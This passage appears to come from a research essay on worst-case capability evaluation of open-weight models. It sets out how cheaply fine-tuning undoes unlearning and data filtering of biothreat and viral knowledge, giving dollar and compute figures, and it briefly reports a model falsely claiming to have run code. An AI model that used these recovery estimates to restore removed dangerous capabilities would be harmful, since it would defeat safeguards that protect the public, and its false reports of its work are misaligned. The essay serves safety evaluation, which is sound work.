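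| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 16 | 29% | 66% | not reported |
| 196 to 252 | 80% | 87% | 29% |
| 392 to 504 | 88% | 95% | 70% |
| 6,272 to 8,064 | 82% | 91% | 70% |
| 100,352 to 129,024 | 93% | 96% | 80% |
| Average score, untrained and fully fine-tuned | 32.7 and 48.0 | 40.3 and 55.2 | 37.2 and 59.5 |

The model specialised in mathematics recovered most slowly, which is odd if slow recovery means that the ability was missing. With about 100,000 trained parameters, it scored 55.0, almost the same as the other larger model's 54.6. Its recovery rate was lower because it reached a higher score with full fine-tuning, which is the reference for that rate. The recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the reference score, and changing the reference can change whether training appears to have revealed the ability or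 taught it.

### Counting the bits

Donoway and colleagues measure the information more directly, using excess description length (EDL). EDL relies on a standard link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, recording that answer with the model's help takes −log₂ p bits. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero bits for a probability of 1.

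The calculation has four steps.

1. Before training on each example, note how many bits the current model needs for the correct answer, or label.
2. Train on the example, move on to the next, and add up the bits over the first pass through the data.
3. Finish training, with further passes if they help, and measure the average number of bits per label on new examples.
4. Multiply that average by the number of training examples and subtract it from the total in step 2.

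In symbols,

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th label just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average cost on new ones.

The paper explains this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, compressed using the model's current predictions, and both train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. The total length of her message is the sum in the formula. Part of that length encodes details that the finished model would still fail to predict in new examples. The rest is the EDL, which measures what the model has learned about the task in general. If Alice sends random answers, there is nothing general to learn, so the expected EDL is zero however long they train.

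In an invented example, two models are fine-tuned on four-option questions. Before fine-tuning, both assign equal probability to every option, so each label takes 2 bits to encode. The first model already has the ability and needs only one example to identify the task, after which each label takes 0.2 bits. The second has to learn the subject, and each label takes 0.1 bits less than the one before.

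After four examples, the first model has used 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.6 bits. The finished model would need 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 bits, so the EDL is 1.8 bits. The second model has used 2.0 + 1.9 + 1.8 + 1.7 = 7.4 bits, and its finished version would need 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 bits, so the EDL is 1.0 bits. With more examples, the second model's EDL becomes larger than the first's.

| Examples | Revealing: total EDL | Per example | Teaching: total EDL | Per example |
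|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 bits | 0.45 | 1.0 bits | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.8 bits | 0.20 | 4.5 bits | 0.50 |
| 18 | 1.8 bits | 0.10 | 17.1 bits | 0.95 |

After 18 examples, both models need 0.2 bits per label. They also started at the same level, so their scores before and after training would not distinguish them, but the second model absorbed more than nine times as much information as the first. The per-example figure falls from the start when training reveals an ability and rises when training teaches one.

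The rise doesn't last forever. Donoway and colleagues work through a simple case in which a skill consists of K separate pieces, and one example is enough to learn each piece. If knowing a piece saves Δ bits per question, the expected EDL per example is

(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)],

which peaks when n is about 1.79K. For a skill with 100 pieces, the peak comes at about 179 examples. The value is about 0.18Δ at 50 examples and 0.19Δ at 500, so a single measurement can't show whether the model has barely begun or has nearly finished. An evaluator needs the whole curve.

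EDL per example can also fall early because the model is using the first few examples to learn the test's answer format, even if it lacks the skill being tested. An evaluator who stopped there could conclude that training had finished revealing an existing capability when it had only begun to teach one, and so set the ceiling on the model's capabilities far too low. Counting only the bits in the answers, or teaching the format beforehand, reduces this risk.

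### What the bits showed in real models

*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion paper, applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues' list of models for these experiments includes versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, a model with much less knowledge.

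Revealing a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. In many cases a few bits from one example brought out a large part of the model's best performance, which fits the single-demonstration results from password-locked models. The two patterns in the invented example also appeared in practice. EDL per token (a word or word fragment) fell steadily in one case and rose at first in the other. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero.

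In the most convincing experiment, researchers taught models a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information the models needed from training on a related task. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and training that had previously looked like it taught the task now looked like it revealed an existing capability. This is better evidence than a comparison between easy and hard tasks, because the task stayed the same and only the model's earlier training differed.

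It also makes METR's hypothetical biology start-up more worrying, because attackers who build on its published model may only have to reveal capabilities the company paid to teach it. By contrast, developers who filter dangerous material out of the original training data are trying to ensure that attackers have to teach the model those capabilities themselves.

A different measure gives similar results. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. A program's length includes any compressed examples, prompt or trained add-on it contains. Before adaptation, their pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program about 275 times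 as long raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones brought no substantial improvement.

Pre-trained models often needed far more information to reach their best scores. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed up to about 6 gigabytes on the same mathematics test. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped. Some of that difference may be because the developers included training problems from the same benchmarks. An early plateau on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a plateau would come early in a field like virus work, where the developers have probably given the model much less practice.

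As a shortcut, evaluators often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning once EDL passes about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when training reveals a capability, or somewhere above 1 bit when it teaches one. They don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these thresholds. An adapter with 10 million parameters might therefore be too small for a new skill that takes more than roughly 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The score would flatten, and the evaluator could mistake the adapter's limit for the model's.

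Parameter counts are only a rough guide to this limit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* that adapters store a couple of bits per trained parameter, but that their capacity follows the number of parameters less regularly than one would expect.

### Applying the measures to a dangerous capability

These methods all need a finished model for comparison. Recovery compares a small effort with full fine-tuning, and EDL uses the loss of the final trained model. Evaluators making a worst-case estimate don't have the best fully trained model. They can substitute their own best attempt, but they would learn only how quickly training approached that attempt, not how much better another attempt might perform.

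Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results show how large that gap can be. Their best adaptation of pre-trained SmolLM3 reached 58.4% on GSM8K, a very well-studied test of school mathematics, while the version with the developers' full post-training reached 82.8%. Anyone who took the first figure as the model's limit would have underestimated it by more than 24 points.

*Bits That Count* proposes using EDL to estimate the maximum amount of predictive information that training can transfer from data into a given set of parameters. This helps judge whether evaluators made full use of the examples they had, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what better examples would add. Donoway and colleagues say it is an open question whether the trend in EDL can reliably predict capability ceilings.

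A model can also get better at predicting text without getting better at a task. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters got better at predicting the text of held-out solutions, but their reasoning improved little or got worse. EDL would still count the better prediction as information learned, so an evaluator should plot task scores alongside EDL.

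The opposite mistake is more dangerous. EDL is averaged over all the test questions, so a skill that matters in only 1% of them contributes about 1% of the bits it saves on each of those questions. If that skill is needed for the one step in a laboratory procedure that amateurs can't manage, a tiny change in EDL could accompany a large change in risk.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows some of the practical obstacles. The biology training added less than browsing and the removal of refusals, and an EDL curve might have helped show whether the specialised data revealed a capability or taught it. But OpenAI trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Bits also don't translate directly into money. A correct answer that carries two bits may cost a few cents to obtain for a mathematics test but require a day of a virologist's time in a laboratory.

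Even a perfect measurement would depend on the training method. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL changes with the learning rate and other settings, because some training procedures extract information more efficiently than others. Parameter counts and program lengths likewise depend on the method somebody got to work. They can prove that a given number of parameters or length of program is enough to bring out an ability, but not that it is necessary, because a method that needs less may exist.

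One partial remedy is to compare the model with a control. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained random fractions of an adapter on examples of unwanted behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have run computer code. Other researchers had already found that behaviour in a Qwen model, and training 5% of the adapter produced 64% of the effect of training all of it. For two behaviours that nobody had found in the model, training 5% produced none of the effect. Training the whole adapter hid this difference because the model could then learn any of the behaviours.

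Evaluators can't adopt a fixed cut-off because the useful fraction of the adapter varied. A Gemma model's tendency to express distress showed clearly at 5% in one comparison but needed 15% to 25% in another. Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that the models were capable of all along, not dangerous skills, and they have not compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit. To use the method on virology, an evaluator would need a similar model known to lack the skill, or a comparable skill that the model is known to lack, and neither is easy to find.

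Another comparison requires only one model. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes training models on labels they produced themselves, with checks for consistency. With about 2,000 examples, this achieved 91% to 99% of the improvement from training on correct labels. With about 30,000, the gap was larger, probably because the correct labels had begun to teach the models something new, though errors in the self-made labels could also explain some of it. If the advantage of correct labels keeps growing with the dataset, an evaluator has good reason to suspect that training is teaching the capability, and to collect more data before treating the score as an upper limit.

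## How much compute restores knowledge that developers removed?

Developers who don't want a model to help with weapons or hacking can try to remove the relevant knowledge, either by training the finished model to forget it (unlearning) or by filtering the material out of the data before training starts. Researchers have undone unlearning within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, at almost no cost. Filtering withstands much more fine-tuning, but in the study with the most careful costing of a full recovery, the computing cost less than $80, though suitable training data can cost far more.

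The gap between unlearning and filtering makes sense if unlearning only hides knowledge, so an attacker has to reveal it through fine-tuning, whereas after filtering the attacker has to teach it. When a developer has removed knowledge from a model, a worst-case estimate depends less on the model's initial low score than on how much compute somebody would need to restore that knowledge.

### Unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in place

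A training step is one update of a model's weights, made after the model processes one batch of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can consistently undo earlier safeguards for open-weight models within several hundred steps or fewer. It cites, among other work, studies by Che and colleagues (2025) and by Deeb and Roger (2024).

Their own experiments help explain why. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same kind of text without documents their filter had flagged as related to biological threats. They also applied circuit-breaking, the technique behind the tougher locked models in *The Elicitation Game*, to a model trained on the unfiltered text. Then they fine-tuned the models on general encyclopedia text. The filtered models knew no more about biological threats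 than before, but circuit-breaking rapidly stopped working. General text is unlikely to have taught the model about biological threats, so circuit-breaking had probably left that knowledge in place.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar contrast using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared models trained on filtered data with a model treated by RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal signals towards random values on the unwanted subject. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text. During fine-tuning on medical text, the RMU model's errors fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

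So scores at release can rank safeguards in the wrong order. RMU looked strongest until it was attacked, and circuit-breaking beat filtering on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice biology questions but was far less durable.

### How much longer filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues attacked models they had trained on filtered data with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. These models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

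Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of that attack in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They use the hours that O'Brien and colleagues reported to estimate that one full run took about 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

That conclusion goes a little beyond what the experiment showed. O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as the amount of training their models withstood, and they don't give a point at which the lost knowledge had fully returned. The $50 is therefore the price of the longest attack they tried. Full recovery may cost more, though they acknowledge that their result is modest in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more cheaply.

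Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A document filter has to keep or discard an entire article, even if only two of its sentences are about medicine. In the milder of the two versions they tried, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the stricter one, it sees a placeholder in their place.

They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing the milder token filter took 3 times as many, and undoing the stricter one took 13 times as many.

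The figure of 1.5 is surprisingly low next to the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for a document filter. One group measured accuracy on questions, while the other measured the prediction of text. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats, so more of it probably gets past a document filter. Whatever the reason, filters differ greatly in strength, and an evaluator can't assume that the fine-tuning needed to recover knowledge removed by one filter will be the same for another.

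Rathi and Radford's best-known figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, means that their largest model with the stricter filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The figure doesn't measure how much compute an attacker needs to restore medical knowledge by fine-tuning directly on medical text, because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the filtered training.

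### From FLOPs to dollars

Researchers usually count training effort in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. An exaFLOP is 10^18 of them. A common approximation for training is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. To turn the total into money, divide it by what a chip really delivers in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price:

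cost = compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per hour.

Maiwald and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 costs $4 an hour and that training achieves 34% of the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a share known as utilisation. One H100-hour then provides about 1.21 exaFLOPs, so an exaFLOP costs about $3.30.

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens, which takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs. That is 10.4 H100-hours and $42, close to the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues calculated from the reported hours on a different chip.

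Different assumptions could change the estimated cost by a factor of about two. Maiwald and colleagues call 34% utilization conservative and cite measurements of 38% to 43% for Llama 3, which would cut the cost by 11% to 21%. At $2 an hour, the price used above for the original training of gpt-oss, the cost would halve. But the formula covers only one successful run. An attacker who needed ten attempts to find good settings would pay ten times as much, which is still only a few hundred dollars here.

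### Restoring what a protein model never saw

The most detailed measurements come from Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They studied protein language models, which train on amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models train on text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models and rely on filtering out viral data as a safeguard.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, following the design of the widely used ESM-2 family. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of about 50 million proteins and others on versions with viral proteins removed. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of the collection. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models of the same size shows how much knowledge the filter removed.

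The filters worked better on larger models. Removing all the viral proteins from the training data, but not their relatives, raised the error in predicting a hidden amino acid in a viral protein by about 0.01 bits at 8 million parameters and 0.25 bits at 3 billion. Performance on other proteins barely changed. The models also became worse at ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the decline was clear only at the two largest sizes. Filtering has a larger effect on bigger models mainly because the unfiltered models improve faster as they grow, which leaves more ability for a filter to remove.

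The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and measured how much compute each one needed to match its unfiltered counterpart. They tested the models only at intervals, so each estimate is a range. The table gives the prediction-task results for the strictest filter, using the viruses for which recovery was slowest.

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | H100-hours | Cost | Share of original training compute |
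|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.04 | under $0.14 | under 0.07% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.24–0.36 | $0.96–$1.45 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–$15 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–$79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The last column comes from the approximation above. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the largest took 6 × 3 billion × 315 billion operations, or 5,670 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 by that gives 0.25% and 0.42%. At $4 an hour, the original training would have cost about $19,000, so the attacker pays between one 400th and one 240th of what the developer did. (The researchers' count for fine-tuning includes an extra term that the approximation leaves out, which makes the shares slightly too high, especially for the smaller models.)

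The $79 is the top of the range for the slowest case. Recovering the mutation rankings at 3 billion parameters took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or $16 to $23. At 650 million parameters, recovering knowledge of proteins from viruses on official control lists cost $4 to $6, less than half the cost for the slowest group. A developer who quoted only the slowest group's cost would overstate the protection for the controlled viruses, which matter most.

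Recovering the removed knowledge made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins. This decline was less than a tenth of the gap on viral proteins that training had closed, and it would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

"Recovered" also means only that a model has caught up with the unfiltered one, and fine-tuning can take it further. On a third task, predicting which parts of a protein touch, the 650-million-parameter model ended 1.87 percentage points above its unfiltered counterpart on viral proteins. A developer who treats the unfiltered model's score as the worst case for the filtered one would therefore underestimate the worst case, for the same reason that a password score is too low for a locked model.

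The true amount of compute needed could be higher or lower for several reasons. The researchers trained each model only once, for 150,000 steps rather than the 500,000 used for the original ESM-2 models. At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter's effect on viral prediction was still growing when training stopped, so a fully trained model might take longer to restore. The researchers tested only one kind of attack, fine-tuning all the parameters, and they think attacks that need less compute are plausible. Their tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, which is not a direct measure of its ability to cause harm.

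### Does size help the defender?

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed for recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, because it rises with model size. They also found that larger models need a larger share of their original training tokens to recover the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in text models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, where recovery took a smaller share of the original training compute as models got larger.

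At least part of this conflict probably comes from how the two groups trained their models. Because the parameter count appears in both the cost of recovery and the cost of the original training, it cancels out, and

share = tokens needed to recover ÷ tokens in the original training.

Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. Rathi and Radford trained compute-optimal models, in which the number of training tokens grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. This difference matters when the tokens needed to recover the removed knowledge are reported as a share of training tokens. Suppose a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to recover. The share triples in Maiwald and colleagues' design, because the number of training tokens is fixed, but falls to 30% of what it was in Rathi and Radford's, because that number grows tenfold.

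More generally, if the tokens needed grow as N^a, where N is the number of parameters, the share grows as N^a in the first design and as N^(a − 1) in the second. If a is between 0 and 1, the share rises with N in the first study and falls in the second. The protein results fit this range, since the share rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 4 while the number of parameters rose twentyfold. This explanation assumes that the length of the original training doesn't affect how many tokens recovery takes, but the protein results suggest that it does, at least somewhat.

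Rathi and Radford chose the attack settings that restored each model's knowledge in the fewest training steps, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same settings for every model size. If those shared settings suited small models better than large ones, they would have made the large models look more resistant than they are.

The evidence that the share keeps rising is weak for the largest models. The token ranges for the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap, so the larger model may not have needed more tokens. It used three to six times as much compute, but it also requires 4.1 times as much compute per token, which could account for the whole increase.

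The two studies disagree least about how many dollars an attacker must spend. In the example with the tenfold larger model, the cost rises thirtyfold under either design, because there are three times as many tokens and each costs ten times as much. Rathi and Radford's largest model took more than a hundred times as much compute to train originally as their smallest, so the share of that compute needed for restoration would have to shrink more than a hundredfold before the larger model became cheaper to restore.

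How much protection that gives depends on the attacker's budget. If recovery took 0.25% to 0.42% of the original training compute for a model like gpt-oss, which took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, it would cost about $21,000 to $35,000 at $4 per H100-hour. The cost would reach $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker, only for models that cost $240 million to $400 million to train. This is a very long extrapolation, from proteins to text and across a factor of more than 10,000 in compute, but it gives little reason to expect that computing costs alone would stop a well-funded attacker. If Rathi and Radford's trend holds, the real share for large compute-optimal models would be lower.

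### Data usually costs more than compute

The dollar figures so far assume that the attacker already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck for language models. They note that WMDP, the set of questions on hazardous knowledge, and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that suitable fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. WMDP is a fairly harmless proxy, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. If the data cost $20,000 and the training $50, compute would be about 0.25% of the total cost.

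Restoring the knowledge may also take more text than anyone has collected. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, counting two passes through the same texts. That is only 0.055% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training. If a full recovery needed the same share as the largest protein model did, it would take 1.4 to 2.3 billion tokens. The computing would cost only about $190 to $320, but the attacker would need roughly ten times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues had, or would have to repeat the same text many times, which probably helps less with each repetition. Their models may have resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning partly because the attack had too little text. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and what fine-tuning on it achieves is not well understood.

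The data for protein models is mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding it from their estimate. When data and computing are cheap, a filter is a weak barrier. They conclude that developers may need to control access to the models or the data. They are fairly optimistic about controlling data, because a model that had never seen a particular family of viruses didn't learn much about it from the others. I am less optimistic that this would block the capability completely, since fine-tuning on permitted, non-viral measurements alone closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap in ranking viral mutations on one set of tests and 33% on another.

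The evidence on Evo 2, a DNA model, is similar but less precise. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, describe such filtering as the default safeguard for models of this kind. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, fine-tuning on viral sequences has partly restored the abilities of concern. The recovery rate can't be calculated because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* adds that filtered models may already contain some of the worrying information, which a simple statistical readout of their internal signals can find. If so, an attacker wouldn't have to teach the model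 that information.

FLOP counts also don't measure the skill that fine-tuning requires. GovAI notes that this kind of fine-tuning has historically taken time and expertise, and Maiwald and colleagues accept that some actors may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model at all. AI agents that can write and run the training code should make lack of skill less of an obstacle.

An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge if they can supply it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit-breaking to the filter stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. A worst-case test of a filtered model therefore has to include both training and a search tool, as OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss did.

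### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's mid-training data, which a model sees late in its original training, and in its practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general coding. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test by 9.5 points, but the model still beat its predecessor, according to The Indian Express.

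Anthropic reported a comparable result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut the model's accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. Both results come from models that no one had yet attacked, and the experience with RMU shows that such results can reveal little about how well the removal withstands an attack.

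Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what it would cost to recover Kimi's lost 9.5 points, but the conversion above gives a rough estimate. The Indian Express puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and fine-tuning a model of that size on 305 million tokens would take about 5,500 exaFLOPs, or $18,000. The figure would be lower if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, and higher if the attacker used reinforcement learning, which also requires compute to generate the model's attempts.

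Data is likely to be less of an obstacle in cybersecurity than in biology. Software can check whether a break-in worked, and a model that already solves 81% of such tasks would give reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on. Unlike the developers of Evo 2, Moonshot also has a similar model without the filtering, so it is well placed to measure how much compute a recovery attempt needs to match that model's score.

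## Does the measured ceiling keep rising with more effort?

In the best recent studies, scores on many hard tasks, including most hacking tests, were still rising at the largest budgets, while scores on others levelled off early. The level at which a score plateaus depends on the method as well as the model, so a flat curve alone doesn't show that a model has reached its limit.

### Drawing an effort curve

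An effort curve shows the score at several budgets while the rest of the effort stays fixed. Evaluators usually raise the budget by a constant factor, say from $1,000 to $10,000 to $100,000, and plot it on a logarithmic scale. How they produce the points on the curve depends on which part of the budget they vary.

- For training compute, they can save copies of the model during one long run and test each copy.
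- For data, they have to repeat the training on samples of different sizes, such as 50, 500 and 5,000 demonstrations.
- For inference compute, which is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, they can let every attempt run to the largest budget and record when it succeeded. The same runs then give the score at every smaller budget.

A saturating curve rises and then approaches a limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit this one to reinforcement learning runs:

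R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the limit, C_mid is the budget that produces half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve has the same S-shape as the one for trained parameters two sections ago.

A log-linear curve adds the same number of points, b, every time the budget grows tenfold:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log₁₀(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the budget at which the score is R₀. This can't continue past 100%, but a danger threshold may lie well below that.

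Other curves stay flat and then jump. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned through reinforcement learning to write a kind of program it could not write before. After a warm-up with partial credit, it still fully solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 training steps, and then its score rose sharply. An evaluator who stopped at step 400 would have seen a flat curve near zero, and no formula fitted to those points would have predicted the rise. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern on long tasks. Practice on shorter tasks keeps improving the skills that longer ones need, but the score on the longer ones stays near zero until the model can get through all the steps.

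### Three measurements that fit two ceilings

The invented developer from the first section has a model that becomes dangerous at 70% and scores 58% after fine-tuning. In this example, the 58% is the last of three measurements. The log-linear curve below gains 12 points per tenfold increase in spending. The saturating curve has R₀ = 32, A = 60, C_mid = $10,000 and B = 1.11.

| Training budget | Measured | Log-linear curve | Saturating curve |
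|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| $10,000 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| $100,000 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| $200,000 | – | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| $1 million | – | 70.0% | 59.8% |

Both curves pass through all three points. At $1 million, which OpenAI's assumed attacker could afford, one curve reaches the threshold, while the other has almost stopped rising at 60%. No statistical test on the three measurements can show which curve is correct.

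A longer run can distinguish the curves with fewer questions. At $200,000 the curves are 2.6 points apart, and the test would need more than 1,400 questions for that gap to be twice the standard error. At $1 million they are 10 points apart, and about 90 questions would be enough. An evaluator with money left over should therefore usually spend it extending the run before adding questions.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ambiguity in real data. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning for 200 steps, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over those steps, the two kinds of curve were often nearly indistinguishable, and both fitted very well. When training continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the mathematics-only run stayed closer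 to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run levelled off and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores. A fairly small change in the training data had changed which forecast was right.

Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, but much less reliable for coding and planning. This complicates worst-case estimates because evaluators often have to train on one kind of task and test on another, as OpenAI did for hacking.

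Extrapolation sometimes works well. Khatri and colleagues fitted a saturating curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But the training method was stable and carefully chosen, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the forecast covered only a doubling of the budget. The run would have cost $400,000 at the previous section's rate of $4 an hour for an older chip.

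The researchers generally excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because including the early part of a run made the curves less stable. Several of the fine-tuning experiments described so far used one or two GPU-hours. Those experiments involved different tasks, some of which need far less training, but a curve fitted to such short runs deserves little trust when used to predict the results of much longer ones.

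### Letting the model work for longer

An attacker can also spend money after training, by letting the model work longer on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the broadest measurements of how much this helps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets as high as 100 million tokens per attempt. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and submit new answers after a failed one.

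The table shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks from raising the budget beyond what published tests typically allow. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
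| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Relative to the increase in budget, the TerminalBench score rose about nine times as fast as the SWE-Bench Pro score. Both look almost flat in the third column, but the TerminalBench budget grew by only slightly more than a third. These averages are rough because gains varied widely between models and FrontierMath had only 12 problems.

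McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having flattened if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. On AISI's set of 71 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, none of the ten models met that condition at 50 million tokens. The condition is strict, because each model made 355 attempts, five per challenge, and two late successes were enough to count its curve as still rising. For a worst-case estimate, it is better to err in this direction.

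Larger token budgets substantially raised measured performance on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also estimates the models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours.

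AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. It also found that success rose log-linearly, by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a later study of four agent systems, found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank.

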